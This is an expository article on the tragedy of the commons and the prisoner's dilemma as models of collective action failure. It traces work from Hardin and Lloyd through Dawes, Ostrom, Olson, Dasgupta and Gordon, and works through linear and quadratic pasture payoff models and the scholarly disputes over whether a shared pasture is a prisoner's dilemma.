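# The tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma as models of collective action failure

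## What do the two models say?

The tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma are two models of collective action failure, in which the members of a group each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than they could have been. The first comes from ecology and concerns herders who overgraze a shared pasture. The second comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and concerns two arrested men who must each decide whether to confess. Scholars have applied one or the other to overfishing, pollution, arms races, union membership and voting, and since the early 1970s many have treated the pasture as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

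### The pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture "open to all", on which every herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. For centuries this may do no harm, because war, poaching and disease hold the numbers of people and animals well below what the land can carry. The harm begins once life becomes stable and each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds of selling it, which Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his own part is only a fraction of −1. If ten herdsmen share it equally, he gains about 1 and loses about a tenth.

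A herdsman gains more than he loses by adding an animal, so he adds it. The same holds for the next animal and for every other herdsman who makes the calculation, so they all keep adding animals until they have ruined the pasture. Hardin's herdsmen need not be stupid or unusually greedy to do this. Even one who sees the ruin coming has no reason to hold back, since he would give up a whole animal and avoid only a small part of the damage.

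Hardin used the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) points out in *Reflections on the Commons*. Delay, Dawes and Chaplin (1973), in *The Decision to Pollute*, spelled out the parallel with parents, who may expect companionship, fulfilment and perhaps wealth from a child, while the burden of one more consumer and polluter falls on everyone alive. Hardin also applied the argument to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner bears only a share of the harm from his waste, and that share costs him less than cleaning the waste would. Hardin's remedies were private property and coercion that the people affected agree to.

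Hardin took the pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who published *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* in 1833. In the passage that EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* singles out, Lloyd began with a man who puts more cattle into his own field. If the grass is already fully used, the man gains nothing, because whatever the new animals eat is taken from his existing herd. On a common, most of what they eat is taken from other people's cattle. In *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making* (1974), the psychologist Robyn Dawes considered this a somewhat minor point in Lloyd's essay and gave Hardin most of the credit for developing it.

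The words "open to all" are important to Hardin's model because they describe open access, where anyone may use the resource and no rule limits use. Common property, by contrast, is held by a defined group that can exclude outsiders and set rules. Ostrom's example is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers work the same waters. Every September they list the licensed fishers and the usable fishing sites, and draw lots for starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so that all the fishers get turns at the best sites. Anyone who goes to a good site out of turn will probably meet the fisher whose turn it is. Hardin's pasture has no such arrangements, and according to EncycloSearch he later said that he should have called his article "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons".

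The terms "open access" and "common property" describe the rules for using a resource. Economists use two other terms to describe the physical character of a good. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is hard to keep people from using, and one person's use leaves less for others. A public good, such as a lighthouse or national defence, is just as hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. A pasture is a common-pool resource whether or not its users have rules.

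### The prisoners

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation in California, had two people play the same small game a hundred times for pennies. If both players had followed the mathematician John Nash's theory, one would have earned nothing over the hundred rounds and the other 50 cents. If they had cooperated throughout, the first would have earned 50 cents and the second a dollar (Roth, 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*). The pair whose play Flood (1958) reported in detail in *Some Experimental Games* earned 40 and 65 cents. Dresher and Flood took this as evidence against the theory. Nash replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people make one long game rather than a hundred separate ones.

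Roth recounts that the mathematician Albert Tucker saw the game on Dresher's blackboard a few months later and made up the story about prisoners, which he used for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The story is certainly better known than the payoffs. In *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (2000) wonders whether the discoverers were the two men who came up with the payoffs or the one who came up with the story.

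*Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the police hold two accomplices in separate rooms and offer each the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, both serve five years. If both stay silent, both serve one. Each prisoner reasons that confessing cuts his sentence from ten years to five if his partner confesses, and from one year to none if his partner stays silent. So both confess and serve five years, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

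Game theorists drop the prison story and keep the ranking of the outcomes. They call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting." Each cell of the table below lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting alone (5). R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating alone (0). Any two-person game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Some theorists add the condition that 2R exceed T + S, as it does here (6 against 5). Without it, two players who met repeatedly could do better by taking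 turns defecting than by cooperating every time. Dawes left the condition out of his definition because he was considering only a single play.

A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff, given what the others do. In this table, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore the best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy.

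A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who switched from it to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. If both players cooperate, either could go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Rasmusen notes that the equilibrium can be found by looking either for dominant strategies or for choices that are best responses to each other. The second method is more general, because many games have a Nash equilibrium even though no player has a dominant strategy. In those games, a player has to predict what the others will do.

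In a prisoner's dilemma, a player with the payoffs in the table defects even if he is guaranteed that the other will cooperate. Amadae describes a prisoner who would gladly stay silent if he were sure of his partner, and who confesses only for fear of serving ten years alone. He is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because reassurance would change his choice. The payoffs must also reflect everything the players care about. If a prisoner cares about his partner's sentence or about keeping his word, his own years in jail are no longer the right numbers to put in the table. Amadae complains that textbooks pass over this and leave students thinking that only the pursuit of personal gain is rational.

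### How scholars joined them

Neither Hardin's article nor Tucker's story mentions the other model. The link between them owes much to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), although Olson discussed neither pastures nor prisoners. He argued that, except in quite small groups or where coercion or some other special device is at work, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Political scientists of the time tended to assume that people with a common interest would act together to further it. Economists had long made Olson's point about armies and sewers, which is why governments tax people to pay for them. *Models of Collective Action*, a review, explains that Olson extended the point to the goals of groups in general.

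One of Olson's main examples was the labour union. Higher wages go to every worker in the plant, union member or not, and in a large plant one person's dues hardly affect whether the union wins. Each worker therefore does better to free-ride, keeping the dues and taking the higher wages. Ostrom thinks Olson is less pessimistic than many who quote him. Olson left open whether groups of intermediate size would act, and he defined intermediate size by how noticeable each person's contribution is, not by the number of people.

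Russell Hardin, a political theorist with the same surname as the ecologist, treated Olson's problem as a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* still describes the structure that way and cites him for it. In a later chapter, *The Back of the Invisible Hand*, he complained that scholars in different disciplines had been calling one problem by several names, including collective action, free riding and the prisoner's dilemma.

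Dawes did the same for the pasture. Garrett Hardin had only worked out one herdsman's sum, without asking whether it changes with what the other herdsmen do, and a game needs a payoff for every combination of choices. Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, supplied them. Each of n players receives an amount c. A player who defects receives a further d, but every defection also costs the group d + 1, which all n players pay in equal shares. The cost to the group has to exceed the gain to the defector, as Dawes remarked a year later, or else defecting would only move wealth around. From defecting, then, a player gains

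d − (d + 1)/n

and the number of other defectors does not appear in the formula. As long as d is greater than 1/(n − 1), the gain is positive and defection is dominant.

Dawes proposed trying this with real money. Ten players get $20 each. A player who defects gets another $100, but each defection brings a $120 fine on the group, split equally. The defector's share of that fine is $12, so he gains $88 whatever the other nine do. If all ten defect, each pays $120 in fines and ends up with nothing, whereas each would have kept $20 if no one had defected. The temptation to defect grows with the size of the group because more people share the fine. With the same payoffs, a defector would gain $40 in a group of two and $98.80 in a group of a hundred.

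With two players, Dawes's game is a prisoner's dilemma. At these stakes, T is $60, R is $20, P is $0 and S is a loss of $40. Dawes added in a footnote that some prisoner's dilemmas are not commons dilemmas of his kind. The game in the table above is one of them. In Dawes's game, the gain from defecting is $40 whether the other player cooperates or defects, while in the table it is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

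His 1974 paper, which appeared as a book chapter in 1975, tightened the connection. Dawes defined a social dilemma as a situation in which every player has a dominant strategy and all of them end up worse off for following it. He proved that his commons game is equivalent to a set of two-person prisoner's dilemmas in which each player makes one choice and plays it against every other player at once. In his opening example, three people each secretly put a blue or a red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its player a dollar, while a red chip earns two dollars and costs each of the other two players a dollar. By Dawes's formulas, each person is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, in which T is $1, R is 50 cents, P is nothing and S is a loss of 50 cents. Each player's results from the two dilemmas add up to exactly their payoff in the chip game.

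Dawes also analysed Olson's union, using a model from the psychologist David Messick. Suppose a union's chance of success equals the share of workers who join. With 100 workers, a prize worth $1,000 to each and dues of $50, one more member raises everyone's chance by a hundredth. That is worth only $10 to the person joining, so each worker stays out, although each would be $950 better off if all joined. Dawes showed that whenever Messick's union is a dilemma for workers who maximise their expected gain, it has the same payoff structure as his commons game. Mathematically, then, herders who take too much from a common-pool resource and workers who give too little to a public good face the same problem.

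In 1990 Ostrom wrote that Hardin's model "has often been formalized as a prisoner's dilemma", citing Dawes. In her version, two herders share a meadow that can feed L animals, and each can graze either L/2 or as many as he can sell at a profit. If both keep to L/2, each earns 10 units. If neither does, both earn nothing. If only one does, he loses 1 and the other earns 11. She called the tragedy of the commons, the prisoner's dilemma and Olson's logic closely related, with free-riding central to all three. She also thought them dangerous as a basis for policy, because the prisoners cannot change the district attorney's terms, while people who share a resource can sometimes write their own rules, as the fishers at Alanya did.

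Ostrom chose numbers that make the meadow a prisoner's dilemma, but Dawes's own illustration does not fully fit one. He imagined ten owners who each graze one 1,000-pound bull on a pasture where an eleventh bull would reduce every animal to 900 pounds. The owner who adds it has two 900-pound bulls, a gain of 800 pounds, while the herd as a whole loses 100. Dawes wrote that if all ten add a bull, everyone ends up with nothing, which is what happens if each new bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal. On that assumption, the second owner to add a bull gains 700 pounds, the third gains 600, and the ninth gains nothing. The tenth would replace one 100-pound bull with two that weigh nothing. An owner who expects the other nine to add a bull therefore does better not to add one, whereas restraint is never the better choice for a player in a prisoner's dilemma. The pasture and the prisoner's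 dilemma may therefore be two models that only sometimes coincide.

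## When is a shared pasture a prisoner's dilemma?

Dawes's example of ten bulls is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because the gain from adding a bull shrinks until it becomes a loss. A pasture comes closest to a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from adding an animal stays the same, which happens if each extra animal does the same total damage however many are already grazing. This linear pasture is Dawes's commons game with herders as the players.

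### The linear pasture

N herders each own one animal, worth 1, and each may add a second. Each second animal brings its owner another 1 but does damage d, which all N herders share equally, so each loses d/N. (Dawes instead used d for the defector's gain.) Keeping to one animal counts as restraint, and adding a second counts as overuse.

Suppose k of the other herders add an animal. A herder who restrains gets

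1 − kd/N

and a herder who adds gets

2 − (k + 1)d/N

The difference is 1 − d/N. Since k has dropped out, adding is a dominant strategy whenever d/N is below 1. If all the herders add, each ends up with 2 − d, and if none do, each keeps 1. They are therefore worse off for all adding whenever d is above 1. A prisoner's dilemma needs both, so the linear pasture is one exactly when

1 < d < N

If d is below 1, every herder adds an animal and they are all better off. If d is above N, owners lose more than they gain from an extra animal, so nobody adds one. Dawes needed only one condition because under his rules the group already lost more from each defection than the defector gained.

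Take ten herders and damage of 2. Restraint then pays 1 − 0.2k and adding pays 1.8 − 0.2k.

| Other herders who add | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 0 |

Adding an animal gains a herder 0.8 in every row, yet if all ten herders add, each gets 0 instead of 1. Each added animal gives its owner 0.8 but takes 0.2 from each of the nine neighbours, or 1.8 in total. Even partial cooperation would be better for the herders than everyone adding. If six restrained while four added, the six would get 0.2 each. But any one of the six could raise his 0.2 to 1.0 by adding, so the arrangement would not last unless something else stopped them from doing so.

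With more than two players, T, R, P and S no longer describe the whole game, because some players may cooperate while others defect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Steven Kuhn mentions the most obvious extension, in which every cooperator gets S and every defector gets T whenever the group is split. He doubts that many real situations look like this. Under these payoffs, one defector among ten herders would hurt each of the other nine as badly as nine defectors would hurt the only cooperator.

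Kuhn instead uses three conditions from Molander (1992). The payoffs for cooperating and defecting must both rise as more people cooperate, defecting must always give the individual a higher payoff than cooperating, and each switch from defection to cooperation must raise the group's total payoff. On the linear pasture, each herder who switches to restraint reduces everyone's loss by d/N and raises the total payoff by d − 1. All three conditions therefore hold when d is between 1 and N.

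Kuhn nevertheless reads Hardin's pasture as only a "mild" prisoner's dilemma. In his version, restraint means keeping one's only cow off the pasture, and a herder with no cow there gains little when others restrain too. In *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Voting Game*, Bovens (2015) likewise finds it more natural to give a fixed payoff to a herder who feeds his animal in a barn. In the linear pasture, by contrast, a herder who restrains still has one animal grazing there and loses 0.2 whenever a neighbour adds another.

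### Hardin's figures

Hardin weighed a herder's gain of "nearly +1" from adding an animal against a fraction of a loss of 1. If 1 is the whole loss, then d is 1, and treating the gain as 1 too, the group loses nothing overall. The first of ten herders to add an animal gains 0.9, and the other nine lose 0.1 each. Adding is still the dominant strategy, but once all ten have added, each has 2 − 1 = 1, the same as he started with. If the added animal brings 0.98 instead, to take "nearly" literally, everyone finishes with 0.98, only slightly less.

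Dawes (1980) noted in a footnote to *Social Dilemmas* that the loss, d, must be greater than 1 for a true dilemma to exist. He thought Hardin clearly implied a loss that large, since Hardin went on to describe the destruction of the commons. That is a fair reading, but it makes the tragedy depend on a number Hardin never gave. If each herder adds one animal, d has to reach 2 before they all end up with nothing. If d is between 1 and 2, they overuse the pasture and are poorer for it, but they do not ruin it.

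Partha Dasgupta wrote in 1982 that it would be hard to find a passage as short and famous as Hardin's on the herdsmen that contained as many errors. Diekert (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, quotes the remark and largely agrees. Dasgupta objected in particular to the claim that herdsmen add cattle without limit. Keeping cattle costs money, so each herdsman stops at some point, and whether the pasture survives depends partly on the price of beef or milk relative to that cost. Dasgupta accepted that, without a binding agreement, herdsmen would probably keep too many cattle.

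His criticism therefore means that ruin is not certain, though the herders still face a prisoner's dilemma. The linear pasture has no such natural stopping point, because a herder allowed a third or fourth animal would also gain 0.8 from each of those. On most real pastures, an animal is worth less as the grass thins.

### One owner, ten herders, a thousand

A sole owner cannot be in this dilemma, because with N = 1 no value of d is both above 1 and below N. If d = 2, he gains 1 and loses 2 by adding a second animal, so he keeps only one. Lloyd's man with a field of his own is in the same position.

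From there, the temptation to add an animal grows with the number of herders, as in Dawes's game. With two herders, each bears damage of 1 from an added animal, which cancels the owner's gain. With three, the owner's net gain is a third, and with a hundred it is 0.98. But if every herder adds an animal, this leaves each herder worse off by d − 1, or 1, whatever the size of the group.

This result assumes that the total damage stays the same as the group grows. That makes sense for a fixed loss of grass, which a larger group can spread over more herds. It makes less sense for smoke, since a new resident does not reduce the neighbours' exposure. If one person's smoke lowers the payoff of everyone in town by 0.2, the polluter gains a net 0.8 whether the town has ten people or a thousand. Kuhn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an argument by Brennan and Brooks that in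 realistic cases of public goods the temptation does not depend on the number of players.

Diekert drew a different conclusion from large numbers, arguing that if anyone may enter the pasture, each person's effect on the others is negligible and game theory has no role to play. With a thousand herders and damage of 2, one extra animal lowers each neighbour's payoff by only 0.002. But the payoff to a herder who adds no extra animal still ranges from 1 to about −1, depending on what the other 999 do. Diekert is right that the herder need not predict their choices, but the same is true of anyone with a dominant strategy, including the two prisoners.

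### The dispute over the payoff table

Diekert also tried to write Hardin's story as a table, with one herder on one side and "all other players" on the other. Each cell gives the herder's payoff first, then the payoff to each of the others. The letter ε stands for a small share of the damage.

| | All others restrain | All others add |
|---|---|---|
| One herder restrains | 1, 1 | 1 − ε, 2 − ε |
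| One herder adds | 2 − ε, 1 − ε | 0, 0 |

A herder who expects all the others to add gets 1 − ε by restraining and 0 by adding, so he restrains. Universal overuse is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. Diekert concluded that the herders seemed to face a coordination problem, but noted that Hardin obviously had something else in mind.

Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi (2021), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replied that the table describes chicken, a game in which each player wants to defect if the others cooperate and to cooperate if they defect. They traced this to the top right cell, where all the other herders have added an animal but together reduce the payoff of the one who hasn't by only ε, the same loss that he alone would cause each of them by adding one. This is possible only if there are two herders or if this one herder does as much damage as all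 the others combined.

They corrected this by making every added animal reduce every herder's payoff by the same amount. They also wanted everyone to end up with nothing if all the herders overused the pasture, so that amount had to be 2/N for N herders. With ten herders it is 0.2, which gives the linear pasture with d = 2. The lone restrainer now gets −0.8 and the nine others get 0.2 each.

Even with these numbers, the two-by-two table is misleading because it treats the other nine herders as if they chose as a group. If one herder adds, the nine seem to do best by restraining, since they get 0.8 each if they all restrain and nothing if they all add. But each of them, expecting the other eight to restrain, would get 0.8 by restraining and 1.6 by adding, so he adds. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues therefore replaced "all others" with a separate column for each possible number of defectors.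 In their three-herder example, a herder always gains 1/3 by adding. He gets 4/3 instead of 1 if neither of the others adds, 2/3 instead of 1/3 if one does, and 0 instead of −1/3 if both do.

The reply succeeds against Diekert's table as a model of Hardin's pasture. With ten herders and ε at 0.2, his numbers imply that the lone restrainer loses 0.2 from the first nine extra animals together and would lose another 1.8 from a tenth. One herder's restraint would then be enough to save the whole pasture. That could happen if the grass survived nine extra animals but collapsed under the tenth. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues accept that such a sudden collapse turns the game into chicken, but they think Diekert assumed one without saying so.

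Their own model also has an awkward feature. The lone restrainer finishes with −0.8, although he could presumably get rid of his animal and end up with zero. If no payoff can fall below zero, adding an animal still gains a herder 0.8 when five or fewer others add, but only 0.6 when six do and 0.2 when eight do. If all nine others add, the tenth herder gets nothing either way. Adding is then never worse than restraint and is usually better, which game theorists call weak dominance.

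Carrozzo Magli and colleagues describe this as a weak prisoner's dilemma and say that the results would be unchanged. That is nearly right, since universal overuse is still an equilibrium. But so is any outcome in which nine herders add and one does not, because the one who holds back would gain nothing by adding too. The nine then get 0.2 each, so the group gets 1.8 in total instead of the 10 it could have had.

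They also point out that a tragedy does not require complete ruin. On the linear pasture, however, keeping strict dominance without negative payoffs requires a smaller tragedy. A lone restrainer among ten herders finishes at zero or above only if d is at most 10/9. At that limit, universal overuse reduces each herder's payoff by a ninth, from 1 to about 0.89.

In an appendix, they offer a more general proof, in which ruin leaves everyone with zero and extra animals only make ruin more likely. They assume that one herder's effect on the odds is too small to matter, so he prefers two animals to one. But they also assume that ruin is certain if everyone adds an animal, and in that case the small effect matters. Suppose that two animals are worth 2 and one is worth 1 if the pasture survives, and that the risk of ruin is 95% when nine of ten herders add. The tenth can expect 0.05 if he restrains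 himself and nothing if he adds, so he restrains himself. If the risk were 90% with all ten adding and 89% with nine, he would expect 0.2 from adding and 0.11 from restraint, so he would add. The proof therefore works only if the pasture has some chance of surviving even when everyone overuses it.

Whether payoffs can realistically fall below zero depends on whether people can leave. Diekert observes, in discussing climate change, that fishers can always secure a payoff of zero by leaving the fishery, but nobody can yet leave the planet. Someone who cuts his own emissions still suffers from everyone else's, and his losses can exceed anything he earns. Negative payoffs are therefore more realistic for climate change than for a pasture, where a herder can sell his cattle and leave.

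## What changes when each extra animal lowers the value of the rest?

On the linear pasture, a second animal brings its owner the same gain however many others are grazing. On a real pasture, the grass thins as the herd grows, and every animal gives less milk or meat. Economists usually include this crowding in their models of the commons and let each herder keep any number of animals, rather than just one or two. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal set out such a model in a 1979 book. Dasgupta (2005), in *Common Property Resources*, presents it again and admits that when he drafted it he had no idea how many villages still lived off commons. He and Heal could offer illustrations only from early-modern England.

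### The quadratic pasture

Suppose each animal is worth 120 − Q after subtracting the cost of keeping it, where Q is the total number grazing. With 60 animals on the pasture, each is worth 60, and with 120, each is worth nothing. Only a closed group of herders can graze animals there, but the group has set no limit on how many.

A herder with q animals, whose neighbours have O animals between them, earns

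q × (120 − O − q)

One more animal brings him its own value, 120 − Q, but takes about 1 off each of the q animals he already has. He therefore stops adding when q equals 120 − Q, the point at which he owns as many animals as one animal is worth. Since Q is O + q, his best response is

q = (120 − O)/2

or half of what the others have left. (Herds here can include fractions of an animal, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) For every two animals the neighbours add, he does best to remove one.

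| Animals the others graze | Best number for him | Earnings from that number | Earnings from grazing 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 30 | 900 | 800 |
| 90 | 15 | 225 | −400 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | −1,600 |

No single herd size is best in every row, so he has no dominant strategy. He can rule out herds of more than 60, which would be too large even if he had the pasture to himself. To choose among the remaining sizes, he has to predict what his neighbours will do.

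The herder also has a reason to stop adding animals, which Hardin's herdsman lacks. On the quadratic pasture, when he adds his first animal he has no others to lose value, but his forty-first lowers the value of each of his other forty by 1. Hayakawa (2015), in an article also called *The Tragedy of the Commons*, rejects Hardin's claim that herdsmen add cattle without limit, as Dasgupta had earlier.

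### From one herder to many

In equilibrium, each herder keeps 120 − Q animals, where Q is the total number of animals. Q is the same for every herder, so all the herds are the same size, q. With N herders, q = 120 − Nq. The only solution is q = 120/(N + 1), so there is only one equilibrium.

| Herders | Animals each | Total animals | Total value | Earnings each | Earnings each if the total were 60 |
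|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 400 | 720 |
| 10 | about 10.9 | about 109 | about 1,190 | about 119 | 360 |
| Open access | close to 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 | – |

A sole owner grazes 60 animals because he bears the whole loss when another animal lowers the value of the rest. Sixty is also the best total for a group of any size. Ten herders with six animals each would earn three times what they earn in equilibrium.

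Unlike defection in a prisoner's dilemma, overuse here comes in degrees, and the loss grows faster than the herd. The total value of the pasture is 3,600 − (Q − 60)², so the loss is the square of the number of animals above 60. The 61st animal lowers the total by 1, and the 100th lowers it by 79. When the number of herders rises from two to ten, the herd grows by about 36%, but its total value falls by about 63%.

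Unlike on the linear pasture, the loss also depends on the number of herders. Two herders lose a ninth of what the land could earn, five lose four-ninths, and ten lose about two-thirds.

Dasgupta's general version of the model, in which output need not follow this formula, explains why. He compares the average product of cattle (output per animal) with the marginal product (what one more animal adds to the pasture's total output). In equilibrium, a weighted average of the two equals the price of an animal, with a weight of (N − 1)/N on the average product and 1/N on the marginal product. In the quadratic example, the values are already net of costs, so the weighted average must be zero. With five herders, the average animal is worth 20 and one more would lower the total by about 80. Four-fifths of 20 is 16 and one-fifth of −80 is −16, so the two cancel. A sole owner correctly gives all the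 weight to the marginal product. As the number of herders grows, more of the weight shifts to the average product, which stays positive long after extra animals have begun to reduce the total.

### Gordon's fishery

Economists had worked out the open-access case before Hardin wrote. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation of fisheries reflected the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent is what remains of a resource's yield after paying for the labour and equipment used to obtain it, and a rich fishing ground ought to produce a lot of rent.

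Gordon's explanation was that nobody can keep anyone else out. A fisherman joins if the average catch is worth more than the cost of fishing. Some of what he lands would otherwise have gone to the boats already there, but he does not compensate them. Boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost, which leaves no rent. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes Gordon's conclusion that this is why "fishermen are not wealthy" although the sea is so rich.

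Hayakawa adds herders to the quadratic pasture one at a time. A sole owner with 60 animals does not want a 61st, because it would be worth 59 but lower the total value of his other animals by 60. A newcomer has no herd to devalue, so he would gain the full 59 from the same animal. He brings in more, the owner cuts back, and they settle at 40 animals each. The newcomer now earns 1,600 and the original owner earns 2,000 less than before, so their combined earnings are 400 lower than the owner's were alone. Each animal is still worth 40, which is enough to attract a third herder.

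Hayakawa considers the one-off game misleading because Hardin was worried about a growing population, and each equilibrium lasts only until the next arrival. But the one-off game still predicts the herds at each stage, so the table above also shows how the pasture fills up over time. *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory*, a set of University of Ottawa class notes, similarly reconciles Gordon with the game theorists by treating open access as the case in which the number of users is arbitrarily large. Each user then has so few animals that adding another hardly lowers the value of those he already has.

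Open access can reduce profit to zero without destroying the pasture. Suppose an animal gives milk worth 150 − Q and costs 30 to keep, which leaves the same profit of 120 − Q. Under open access, 120 animals give milk worth 3,600 and cost 3,600 to keep. A sole owner's 60 animals give milk worth 5,400 and cost 1,800. The herders under open access keep twice as many animals and get a third less milk. The distinction between lost profit and a destroyed pasture is central to Karpoff's criticism of Hardin, who treated the tragedy as physical exhaustion. In Gordon's analysis, users can waste the whole value of a resource that is still intact.

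Gordon's result that all the profit disappears depends on the users being alike. Karpoff points out that some profit remains if their costs differ. If one herder's cost per animal is 20 lower than everyone else's, he still makes 20 on each animal when the total reaches 120. He would stop at 20 animals, by the same rule as before, and earn 400.

An entry cost makes the herd slightly smaller than under free entry, but it doesn't preserve the profit. If every herder has to spend 100 to set up on the pasture, newcomers stop arriving once there are eleven herders with ten animals each. Each animal is then worth 10, so each herder earns 100, which only covers his entry cost. A village that closed the pasture after the second herder would keep 3,200 of the possible 3,600, even though both herders would still overgraze. The prisoner's dilemma can't represent this remedy because the number of players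 is fixed before the game starts.

### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Dasgupta and Heal wrote that the problem of the common is "not formally identical to an N-person version of the prisoners' dilemma game" (quoted in Runge's 1981 *Institutions and Common Property Externalities*), because the herders have no dominant strategy. Dasgupta repeated this in his 2005 paper and in a 2015 lecture, *Exploitation as Cooperation*. The claim applies to herders who can pick any herd size. If they can choose between only two sizes, whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on which two.

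Runge, drawing on a 1962 paper by Davis and Whinston, traces the difference to how one herder's animals enter another's costs. On the linear pasture the neighbours' animals make a herder poorer without changing what his next animal would earn him. Runge calls costs of this kind separable, because they split into a part that depends on his own herd and a part that depends on everyone else's. On the quadratic pasture with two herders, the first earns

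120q₁ − q₁² − q₁q₂

and the last term multiplies the two herds together. The more animals his neighbour has, the less he gains from adding one. Runge finds separable costs very implausible for grazing, since few would expect another cow to do the same harm on an empty range as on a crowded one.

Crowding also limits the link that Dawes found between taking too much from a common pool and giving too little to a public good. Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) argue in *The Role of Rivalry* that the two problems cannot have the same game structure when one person's use reduces what others get from theirs.

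Users can lack a dominant strategy even when the damage is of an ordinary kind. *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics* (Runge, 1984) models users who each benefit from their own output and suffer damage that depends on the total. If damage rises in a straight line, each user's best output is the same whatever the others do, so he has a dominant strategy. If each extra unit does more damage than the last, his best output falls as the others expand, so he has no dominant strategy. The same pasture could therefore fit the first case when lightly grazed and the second when crowded.

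Other writers see a prisoner's dilemma in the same equations. *Managing a Commons*, a chapter of teaching notes from American University, derives the two-herder equilibrium for any pasture on which value falls in a straight line, and concludes that it "has the formal structure of a prisoner's dilemma". The chapter gives two reasons: both herders would profit if both cut back slightly, and if only one cuts back, the other has an incentive to graze more. The second reason instead supports Dasgupta and Heal, because in a prisoner's dilemma one player's restraint does not change the other's best choice, which is always to defect.

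Dasgupta and Heal are therefore right about the definition, but the notes are right that the conflict between individual and group survives. At the two-herder equilibrium, a herder who removed one animal would lose 1 and his neighbour would gain 40, but he keeps the animal because he gets none of that gain. If both kept 30 animals, they would each earn 1,800 instead of 1,600, but either could then raise his own earnings to 2,025 by keeping 45, leaving the other with 1,350. Dasgupta himself says that all the herders could profit from cooperating.

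Runge drew a stronger conclusion from the lack of a dominant strategy. In 1981 he argued that uncertainty about what others will do is the main cause of overexploitation, and in 1984 he wrote that if users could agree and each expected the rest to keep to the best level, there would be no reason to expect them to overproduce. But in the quadratic pasture, a herder who is certain that his neighbour will graze 30 animals still has a reason to overgraze, because he does best by grazing 45. Two herders who predict each other perfectly still end up with 80 animals between them. Dasgupta objected that Runge's argument depends on villagers keeping their word simply because they gave it, which he called "a pleasant assumption, not much more".

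Uncertainty does make the equilibrium harder to reach. Two herders can reach it by reasoning alone. Neither will graze more than 60 animals, so neither should graze fewer than 30, so neither should graze more than 45, and the range keeps narrowing until only 40 is left. This does not work with three or more herders, because a herder's neighbours might graze 120 between them or none, so any number from 0 to 60 could be a sensible choice. The herders would probably have to learn from watching one another.

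Without a dominant strategy, one herder's restraint also does less good. On the linear pasture, a herder who holds back an animal leaves one fewer on the grass, since nobody else's decision changes. On the quadratic pasture, the others respond by adding animals of their own. If one of two herders cuts his herd from 40 to 30, the other's best response rises to 45, which undoes half the reduction. If one of ten gives up grazing, the other nine expand to 12 animals each, and the total falls only from about 109 to 108. Under open access, newcomers replace every animal he removes. Karpoff found an early description of this in a 1919 report on overfishing in Alaska by the government biologists Gilbert and O'Malley. Whatever fish one canner spared for spawning, they wrote, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

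## Which other games can a shared resource be?

A herder on the quadratic pasture has to predict what his neighbours will do before he can choose the size of his own herd. Players have the same problem in three simpler games: the assurance game, chicken and the threshold game. None of these is a prisoner's dilemma, because whether a player does better by limiting his use or by overusing depends on how many others overuse.

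### Reversing one preference

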